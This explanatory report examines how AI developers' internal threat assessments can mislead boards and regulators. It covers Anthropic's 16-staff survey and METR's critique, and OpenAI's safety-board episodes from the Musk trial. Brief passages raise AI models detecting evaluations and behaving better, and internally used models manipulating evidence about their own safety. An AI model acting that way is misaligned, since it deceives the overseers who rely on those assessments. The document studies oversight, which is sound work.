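# Internal threat assessments at AI developers and how oversight bodies can be misled by them

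## What these assessments are, who relies on them and how they can mislead

An internal threat assessment is a document in which an organisation uses its own evidence to judge a danger from its product, an attacker or a rival. Drug manufacturers write them about side effects, electricity companies about floods at their power stations, and intelligence agencies about foreign governments. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, write them about what those models could do if people misused them or if they acted without being told to.

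An oversight body is anyone entitled to check the organisation, such as a board, an internal safety committee, a regulator, a legislature, a court or an appointed outside reviewer. These bodies decide whether a release goes ahead or a law passes, largely on evidence that the company controls. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that AI developers have the fullest information about their models' abilities and risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that AI development is so opaque that it is difficult or impossible for outsiders to verify a company's safety claims.

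Most published assessments concern the developer's own models. With a new model, a developer usually publishes a system card, which describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, which are written arguments about how much danger its models pose, with the supporting evidence. Anthropic's first Risk Report, of February 2026, runs to more than a hundred pages, and its table of contents has one entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". (Redaction is the removal of information from a document before others see it.)

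Threat-intelligence reports deal with people who misuse the models. OpenAI regularly publishes accounts of malicious uses it has disrupted. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, credits OpenAI for this. Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign it labelled GTG-1002 to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so its report on the campaign made a judgement about a foreign state as well as an attacker.

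Assessments of rival companies are harder to find in public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, requires one if Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and justifies going ahead partly because other developers pose much of that risk anyway. Anthropic must then set out what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards. It calls this kind of justification marginal risk analysis, and admits that it will often not know what its competitors are doing.

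### From the test to the regulator

Suppose Anthropic wants to know whether a new model could replace its researchers. That ability is one of the company's capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Under the version of its policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the model and draft the Risk Report.

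Information can already go missing at this stage, and readers are unlikely to notice because the report may show no sign that a test wasn't run. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. A model tested without them may look weaker than it is. Anthropic had recorded the omission in its internal report and thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

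The experts then turn the results into a judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force. But it conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", such as a survey of 16 of its own staff. A summary of opinions can easily leave out doubts and minority views.

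Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, then comment on weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, who make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who can appoint directors, receive the report only after that. They also get the internal comments, which is a real protection, but only for objections that somebody wrote down. The directors are usually reading about a decision that the executives have already made. However, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the case for going ahead.

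Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a panel of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Some evidence can be lost at each step. The advisory group may examine test results in detail, but a director may see little more than the group's recommendation and leadership's decision.

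Outsiders see even less, because Anthropic may redact the public version of a Risk Report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous details from misuse. It commits to disclosing that each redaction exists, and it shares the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misled. External review, in which people the developer does not employ assess the evidence, is compulsory only if the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the redactions are so heavy that a reader could not judge the conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the research threshold as a very high bar. Since April 2026 the trust can also request a review, and the choice of reviewers needs its approval.

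Regulators read safety frameworks written by the developers themselves. These frameworks are the policies by which developers manage catastrophic risk. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs.

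### Four histories behind one number

The same sentence in an assessment can come about in very different ways, as an invented example shows. A developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes 20 per cent of a set of simulated computer break-ins. Its safety committee learns from a memo that the new model completed 8 per cent, but the model would complete 31 per cent with the software tools that a real attacker would have.

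The memo may contain an honest error. Perhaps the engineers meant to give the model those tools, but a configuration fault switched them off and nobody noticed. The author believes the 8 per cent figure and does not know that a better test would produce a different one.

Or a manager may have influenced the conclusion through the choice of method, which is called *shaping*. The manager expects the model to score high with tools, so asks the team to test it only without them. The memo states the test conditions accurately and contains nothing false, but the 31 per cent score does not appear in the company's files because no one ran the test that would have produced it.

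In *selective presentation*, the team ran both tests, but the author reports the 8 per cent result and leaves out the 31 per cent one. *Fabrication* means inventing or altering evidence, or stating what the author knows to be false, as when the only test gave 31 per cent and somebody wrote 8.

The committee reads "8 per cent" in every case. To tell the cases apart, it would need the logs of the runs, the list of tests that the team planned and dropped, and probably the messages between the manager and the team. Even these may not be enough, because a test without tools is cheaper and quicker, and a manager could choose it for legitimate reasons. Whether the choice was a poor one or an act of shaping depends on what the manager was trying to achieve. The boundary between selective presentation and fabrication is easier to draw. Omitting the 31 per cent result is selective presentation, but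 it becomes fabrication if the author adds that "no test exceeded the threshold".

### Why the error can run in either direction

In the example, the developer understates a danger, and it has a clear motive to do so. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks, so a score just below the threshold saves work and time. *Catastrophic Liability* describes competition as pushing companies to put rapid capability gains ahead of thorough safety practice.

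Two episodes in the summer of 2026 made it clearer that dangerous capabilities can lead to a model being suspended or restricted. The US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, according to the Future of Life Institute. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it. Neither episode is evidence that a company slanted an assessment, but a developer that has watched both knows that a frank finding may delay its product.

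Developers can also benefit from overstating a threat. Overstatement can justify secrecy, since public safety is one of Anthropic's accepted grounds for redaction and a more alarming account of a model supports withholding more about it. It can also justify speed, especially when the threat is a rival. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right, but how strongly it supports any particular decision depends on how careless the rivals are, and Anthropic itself supplies that estimate. Requiring the board and the trust to approve such a decision only partly addresses this, because it involves more people without giving them an independent source of information about competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards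 weaken across the industry.

Companies also have financial and regulatory motives to inflate threat assessments. A technology that sounds powerful enough to be dangerous may also sound worth funding, and a danger that only a few large firms can manage is an argument for rules that only large firms can meet. There is little evidence that companies act on the regulatory motive. Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’* (2026) covers research that found examples of AI firms using "corporate capture", in which regulation and public bodies come to serve corporate interests. But companies can influence policy without inflating threat assessments.

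A developer's incentives conflict, so it might understate the danger from its own model in one document and overstate the danger from an attacker or a competitor in the next. An overseer therefore cannot simply adjust every report for optimism.

### Controlling what others can know

Much of this control happens outside any single document. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort the methods into four groups.

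They call one *information generation*, which means influence over what research happens and how. The manager who never scheduled the test with tools is an example. They use *information visibility* for what the firm shares, both inside and outside the company, so a result that stays within one team and never reaches the safety committee counts. They use *perceived information credibility* for shaping how people interpret risk evidence and whether they trust it. A developer could do this by choosing a friendly reviewer or casting doubt on a critic's methods. Tobacco is the standard cautionary example, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes from it that transparency alone is insufficient, since companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available.

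The remaining group, *information acknowledgment*, means avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. It may matter more for AI developers than it first appears, because many of their duties begin when the company reaches a conclusion. Anthropic's compulsory external review, for example, applies to a model only "if we conclude" that it crosses the research threshold. A company could have all the relevant results, hide none of them, and still postpone the duty by calling the question open. This practice is hard to prove because sometimes the question really is open.

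Ezell and Bucknall accompany their classification with seven kinds of remedy. Some would move risk assessments outside the firm or mandate experiments that it might prefer not to run. Others would make disclosure safer by limiting confidentiality and protecting people who report risks. The classification describes what firms could do and what other industries have done, but it is not a finding that any particular AI developer has done it.

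### Models that never leave the building

All of these practices are easier when outsiders cannot use the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The most advanced systems exist inside the company first, and Stix and colleagues expect a growing number to stay there, because a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more as a private advantage than as a product.

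Customers complain about a released model, academics test it and hobbyists try to break its safeguards, so outsiders may notice if its system card badly misdescribes it. An internal model doesn't get this outside scrutiny, and it may run with different safeguards and wider permissions than the public version. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies use such systems with little scrutiny, but say there is no public evidence either way. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still described external oversight of these deployments as limited.

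SB 53 requires a developer's published framework to cover internal deployment. Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if it determines that the model's misaligned behaviour or use in automated research could pose significantly greater risks than those of models in an earlier report. This includes, at a minimum, any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, if Anthropic determines that a model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly, it gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis, counted from that determination rather than from the model's first day of use.

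Anthropic's policy also raises the possibility that AI systems used heavily within a developer could have the opportunity to manipulate the evidence people use to judge the systems' safety. This possibility has no counterpart in tobacco or pharmaceuticals. If such manipulation succeeded, the staff who wrote the assessment would be among the people misled.

### What independent oversight exists

Stelling and colleagues, at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8 to 34 per cent. The median for risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks, was 20 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 75 per cent, so the low scores do not come from a lack of known methods.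 Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a post resembling a dedicated executive risk officer. The study measures written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. However, outside overseers often have only these commitments to hold a company to, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools for companies than as a means of external accountability.

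The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index supports the same conclusion. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-minus; four of the nine companies failed. The panel's evidence included a questionnaire that only five companies returned, so even this outside check relied partly on what developers chose to disclose. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It remained unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

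## Anthropic's survey of 16 staff and the outside review of it

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the research threshold, which was then the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. It based this decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The fullest outside account of the survey is *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own. METR read the survey questions and corresponded with Anthropic about the answers.

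### Why the decision came down to a survey

Anthropic had built automated tests for this decision. A model that scores below a set mark is too weak to do a researcher's job, so the company can rule out the concern for now. A model that scores above the mark may still be too weak, but the test can't determine whether it is.

Most of these tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the model a score of 0.613 on a set of scaled-down research projects, just above the rule-out threshold of 0.6, which the designer of the tests had chosen by judgement. In another set, the model had to speed up machine-learning code and train small models, and it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks.

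Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports a more awkward result. With an experimental scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work), the model made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic had treated as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. The model did less than half as well with the standard scaffold, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was limited more by current tools than by its underlying ability.

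These results did not show that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, because tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring are a poor guide to whether a model can work for a week on a vague problem. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving. Its best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but it had low confidence in that. Because of these limitations, it also surveyed 16 of its staff.

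In the Risk Report, Anthropic relied on the survey of 16 staff to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. It treated AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, so it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was "very low". Because it judged that the model lacked the ability, Anthropic saw no need to discuss in that section how people used the model or how it behaved. The section is five pages long, compared with 45 on sabotage, and Anthropic said it would need a more comprehensive treatment if it became less confident.

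### What the 16 people answered

Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Its earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure jobs. Eleven of the 16 thought the model was unlikely to reach this threshold. Of the other five (31 per cent), three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible.

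Anthropic then sent direct messages only to those five to clarify what they had meant. It said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the final result in the system card as "0 of 16". Later that month, it wrote in the Risk Report: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

That sentence was wrong about one of the five, who never directly answered whether the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this employee "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but it had still counted a missing answer as a no. In the post accompanying its review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue with how the evidence was presented. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, four of them only after a follow-up,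 and that one person did not directly answer.

METR had got this wrong two months earlier. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different Anthropic document about the same model, METR objected that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result because five people had first answered otherwise. But it also wrote that all five had then changed their answers. The missing answer came out only in correspondence for the later review. Even then, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it had to trust Anthropic's description of the other four.

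### METR's objections to the survey

METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change a report's main conclusion, a significant one adds real uncertainty without overturning it, and a critical one would probably make METR disagree with it. In its original review of the automated-research section, METR raised five significant issues, four minor ones and no critical ones.

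Perhaps the most damaging objection is that the lowest answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. Somebody who thought the idea absurd had to tick the same box as somebody who put the odds at 49 per cent. If all 15 people who ticked it had privately thought 40 per cent, Anthropic would have received the same result. A 40 per cent chance of the ability arriving is not a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but Anthropic's argument for "very low" risk depended on the model lacking the ability, and a 40 per cent chance does not rule it out. METR rated this objection as significant and suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

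A bigger survey would not have fixed that, since 1,600 people ticking the same box would leave the same range open. METR treated the sample size as a minor issue, and it does matter less, but 16 is still a small sample. If Anthropic had picked 16 of its technical staff at random and all had answered no, up to 17 per cent of the whole technical staff could still have disagreed, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Anthropic chose its participants deliberately, so that figure only gives a sense of scale.

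METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately, whatever the options were, and called this another significant issue. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had left it sceptical of how people judge AI's effect on their own work. Anthropic's question was harder still, because staff had to predict the most that anyone could get out of a new model they might have spent little time using. But staff might overrate a model as easily as underrate it, so this objection makes the survey weaker evidence without making a high answer more likely.

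METR expected the survey's wording, by contrast, to push answers in one direction. Anthropic titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level that the threshold would trigger, and opened it by telling staff that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. METR did not think it improper to tell people the purpose, though it found it plausible that they would become somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out. The table with the most important question had a worse label, which asked staff to think about the abilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, and so told them the expected answer before they gave their own. METR rated the wording as a minor issue, and the results don't show how many answers it changed, if any.

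Another minor issue is that staff had considered "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but Anthropic left out "modest" when it described the survey in the Risk Report. A respondent could believe that ambitious new tools would turn Opus 4.6 into a researcher and still truthfully answer "unlikely". This was plausible, given that the experimental scaffold had raised the model's coding score. Anthropic also wrote in the system card that some respondents thought sufficiently powerful scaffolding would already be enough.

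### Acceleration without full automation

Anthropic asked staff about replacing a researcher outright, which would have been too narrow a question even in a perfect survey. METR pointed out that AI could speed up AI research dramatically while people still did part of the work. It gave the example of systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans choose the direction. Progress could then become fast enough to produce the dangers that Anthropic was worried about, such as a sudden shift in the balance of power or models advancing faster than the company's safeguards.

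This objection, which METR rated as significant, is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic's own definition already included acceleration. At the end of the same section of the Risk Report, Anthropic compared its models with its industry-wide recommendations, which apply to models that can fully automate "or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. It judged that its models did not meet that description "in light of the above analysis", but the analysis was mostly about full automation. The evidence on acceleration consisted of the low-confidence estimate of steady progress and staff estimates of how much the model increased their own productivity. The staff estimates ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent, or a doubling of output.

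METR's remaining significant concern was that Anthropic used AI research as a proxy for every other field. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would become automatable before fields such as weapons research. But Anthropic gave no argument for this claim, and METR, which lacked expertise in biology and chemistry, did not investigate it deeply.

### Following up only the worrying answers

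METR classed the selective follow-up as a minor issue. It reasoned that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a questionnaire. But the procedure can bias the result even when nobody feels pressure, as a small calculation shows. The numbers are illustrative and don't estimate what happened at Anthropic.

Suppose 20 per cent of people would switch their answer if a colleague questioned them about it, whichever answer they had given. The survey starts with five high answers and eleven low ones.

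- If Anthropic questions everybody, one of the five high answers should turn low and 2.2 of the eleven low answers should turn high. The expected number of high answers is 4.0 + 2.2 = 6.2.
- If Anthropic questions only the five, one should turn low and the other eleven people never get the chance to reconsider. The expected number is 4.0.

The staff hold the same opinions in both versions and waver equally often. The gap of 2.2 answers comes only from who received a message.

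Four of the five switched. If each had only a 20 per cent chance of switching, at least four would do so less than 1 per cent of the time, so this was probably more than ordinary wavering. Anthropic's explanation that they had misunderstood the threshold would account for it, but so would a persuasive message. Anthropic could have learned more by also questioning some of the other eleven, because a few of them may have misread the question too and imagined a harder threshold than Anthropic meant.

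### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic published the original split in the system card, including the three "likely" answers and the two "already possible" answers, and disclosed the follow-up. The Risk Report refers readers to that part of the card. Anthropic also wrote in the card that its case for ruling out the ability was "more tenuous than for any previous model", and that it expected models in the near future to cross the threshold with high probability. Anthropic is unlikely to have written this if it had wanted to hide the problem. The Risk Report discloses less. Its section on automated research gives only the final "none", though it does state that the ability was harder to rule out than before.

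METR found no reason to think the follow-up had put strong pressure on anyone. It judged Anthropic's summary of the survey and of the pace of progress to be generally consistent with the private information it received. METR learned of the error about the fifth respondent from Anthropic.

Even taken at face value, the five positive answers out of 16 might not have shown that the model was over the threshold. Anthropic said it would expect such a model to receive many positive answers across most or all parts of the company. In explaining their doubts, staff also said that the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself and did not know the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. But Anthropic had set no pass mark in advance, so it could decide what the five positive answers meant after seeing them.

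The company may also have had less to gain from a "no" than it appears. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a certain level of security, which the model already had, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. Anthropic had promised to write that case anyway, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on a subjective judgement about capabilities. The resulting sabotage risk report, which METR reviewed in March, only partly removed that dependence, because METR found that its main evidence for a limit on the model's autonomous abilities was the same survey of 16 people.

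There is no public evidence that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead. These facts fit an honest counting mistake by people who had already concluded that the model fell short. They don't rule out deliberate shaping of the results, since someone chose the table's label and someone decided whom to question again. An investigator would need the questionnaire drafts and the direct messages to establish intent, and an audit designed to detect deception would demand that kind of access.

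METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mostly for reasons that were not in the Risk Report. METR had run its own tests of the model, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. METR wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the published evidence. Some of Anthropic's private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped but was not enough to support the conclusion.

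Much of that outside evidence did not exist when the executives decided. They appear to have been right, but METR considered the evidence they relied on inadequate.

### Publishing a critical review

METR received the private material on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and finished on 27 April. It published on 8 May, three months after the model's release. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the Risk Report nor the review covered.

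A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information from METR's review and, because the two organisations were still piloting the process, to block its publication altogether. Anthropic did neither, and METR would have been free to disclose any redaction. Anthropic also let METR talk publicly about the review while it was under way, which made the veto less dangerous because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. But a reviewer who knows that the company can stop publication may soften a criticism without being asked. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions only.

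METR published two versions of its review. The original deals with the Risk Report as it stood in April. The updated one assumes that Anthropic would correct the claim about the missing respondent and restore the word "modest", so METR dropped both objections and rated the presentation of the evidence as sufficient. METR recommends the original version, with good reason, because anyone who reads only the updated one sees a favorable rating for a corrected text that Anthropic may never have published.

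METR had been more confident in the published evidence when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. Anthropic presented that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered models released that year, as practice for obligations that its policy might later impose. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts and an internal critique, and spoke to key employees. It asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist confirming assumptions the argument depended on, but could not publish the answers. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR concluded that the report's evidence, taken together,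 was rigorous enough to support the finding of low risk.

By March 2026 METR was less comfortable. It agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026). Its main objections were that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better, and that there was too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. METR recommended replacing the staff survey with more rigorous tests, which it believed were still possible to build.

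METR's verdict on the automated-research section in May was harsher still. The three reviews do not cover the same risks, so comparing them is not a reliable way to tell whether quality declined. In all three, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and each time it relied more on evidence from outside the report.

### The same question in August

Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026. Webull (2026), a share-trading platform that carries news, reported that the company again judged its models to be below the threshold for additional safeguards. Anthropic now rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled its pace.

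That estimate addresses acceleration directly, as METR had urged. It seems inconsistent with the February survey, in which the median respondent felt twice as productive with a weaker model. The two figures measure different things, since people can each produce more without the whole project advancing at the same rate. Even so, the contrast supports METR's doubts about using employees' impressions to judge how fast AI research is moving. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The same problem had led it to use the survey.

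In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review, and urged it to do so next time.

The August report also disclosed an internal model that Anthropic called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model appeared more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic had no plan to release it. METR had accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used that model for months, but outsiders have no such record for Model 2.

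## What OpenAI's directors and safety board were told, 2022 to 2024

METR could check Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had written down the questions and most of the answers. At OpenAI, executives settled some questions about safety reviews in conversation. Outsiders know about those conversations largely because Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, jurors heard sworn testimony from former executives and directors about what Altman had told them.

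Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous quote in a newspaper because witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. But witnesses can still be mistaken or honestly repeat what a colleague told them, and the most damaging document in the case contains a lot of such secondhand information.

### The safety board and the directors

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes OpenAI's deployment safety board as an internal panel that reviewed new models before release. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, report that Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The safety board could review a model only after somebody submitted it. If an executive decided that a model was exempt, the safety board might never learn that there was a model to review.

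The directors had more power than the safety board but had less information. They sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's commercial business and could dismiss the chief executive. Tasha McCauley, who became a director in 2018, told the court that their mandate was "to be able to oversee the for-profit underneath us". She also said this only worked if the company's leaders kept the directors informed, as Piedmont Exedra reported.

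By autumn 2023, three of the six directors were company executives: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were independent. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the company's offices only about as often as the directors met.

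### GPT-4 in India and the launch of ChatGPT

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former member of an OpenAI team that prepared for highly capable AI, described this under oath. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected because she thought OpenAI needed to establish reliable habits before its models became more powerful.

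TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian release among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. The release is weak evidence of deception, because Campbell's reported testimony does not establish that Altman ordered it or hid it from anyone. It is better evidence of a gap in the safety board's authority, since a partner that already had the model could release it to users without waiting for a review.

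The directors were also not told beforehand about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and she came to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch of that size without any communication. Zilis has close ties to Musk, but Toner's account supports her claim that the board was not informed.

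The directors did not know ChatGPT was coming, so they could not ask about its safety reviews. That was enough to keep them from overseeing it, even if nobody told them anything false.

Press accounts of the trial give fewer details about what Altman told the directors when they did discuss safety approvals. Toner said in a 2024 podcast, not under oath, that Altman had given them inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes. McCauley testified more broadly that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and lacked confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions. In its account of her testimony, TechCrunch also reported that Altman lied to another director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner from the board.

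### What Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo

The most specific allegation about a safety review comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In a sworn video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever's deposition identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

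Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board.

Murati found the discrepancy with a simple check. Altman had attributed the exemption to a particular department, and she asked someone who could speak for it. She didn't need to know whether GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous or which man was right, because sending the model for review was the cautious choice either way.

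It also depended on Murati being the one who heard the claim. According to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*, she ran the company's safety teams, along with engineering, research and product. She therefore had a reason to ask Kwon and the standing to get an answer. The safety board could not have checked a statement that nobody had passed on to it. An independent director could have called Kwon, but only after learning that somebody had cited the legal department.

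Murati's check established that the two accounts differed, but not why. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". Many reports turned this into a statement that he had lied, which is a slightly stronger claim than the one she was asked about. If Altman knew that the lawyers had not granted an exemption, he fabricated his statement, but he might have honestly misunderstood a conversation with Kwon, or Kwon might have expressed himself differently to him and to Murati. Murati's answer is first-hand evidence of what both men told her, but not of what Kwon had earlier told Altman.

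Her wider testimony makes an innocent misunderstanding somewhat less likely. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Asked whether he had been honest with her by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and said, "not always". Such a habit would fit the GPT-4 Turbo episode, though it wouldn't prove what he knew then.

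Altman rejected the general accusation under oath. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Neither account includes a specific answer from him to the sworn allegation about GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department.

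Two stronger versions of the story also circulated, but both are doubtful. Molo contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, but Murati, the best witness for Molo's side on this point, said she had sent it for one. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a news report on McCauley's testimony, connects the supposed legal exemption to a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. Campbell had described the Indian release as a version of GPT-4, and Peters' account of Murati's evidence does not mention India, so the report may have merged two separate episodes.

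Murati did not present herself as a safety whistleblower. She said that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her. The safety review was one example of the problem. I don't think this makes the example unimportant, since

 the safety board could only do its job if executives described its rules to each other accurately.

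### From Murati's screenshots to Altman's dismissal

The independent directors learned of the GPT-4 Turbo episode from a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent them in 2023. They had asked him for supporting screenshots after he raised concerns about Altman. He wrote on the first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", and titled one section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the deployment safety board).

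The memo is evidence of what the directors received, but it isn't a second source for what happened. Sutskever testified that every screenshot in that section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. A director who heard the story from Murati and then read it in the memo might have mistaken the memo for independent confirmation.

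When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on this, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. In the memo he had suggested several people for the directors to talk to. He did not know whether the directors had done so, and did not recall discussing it with them.

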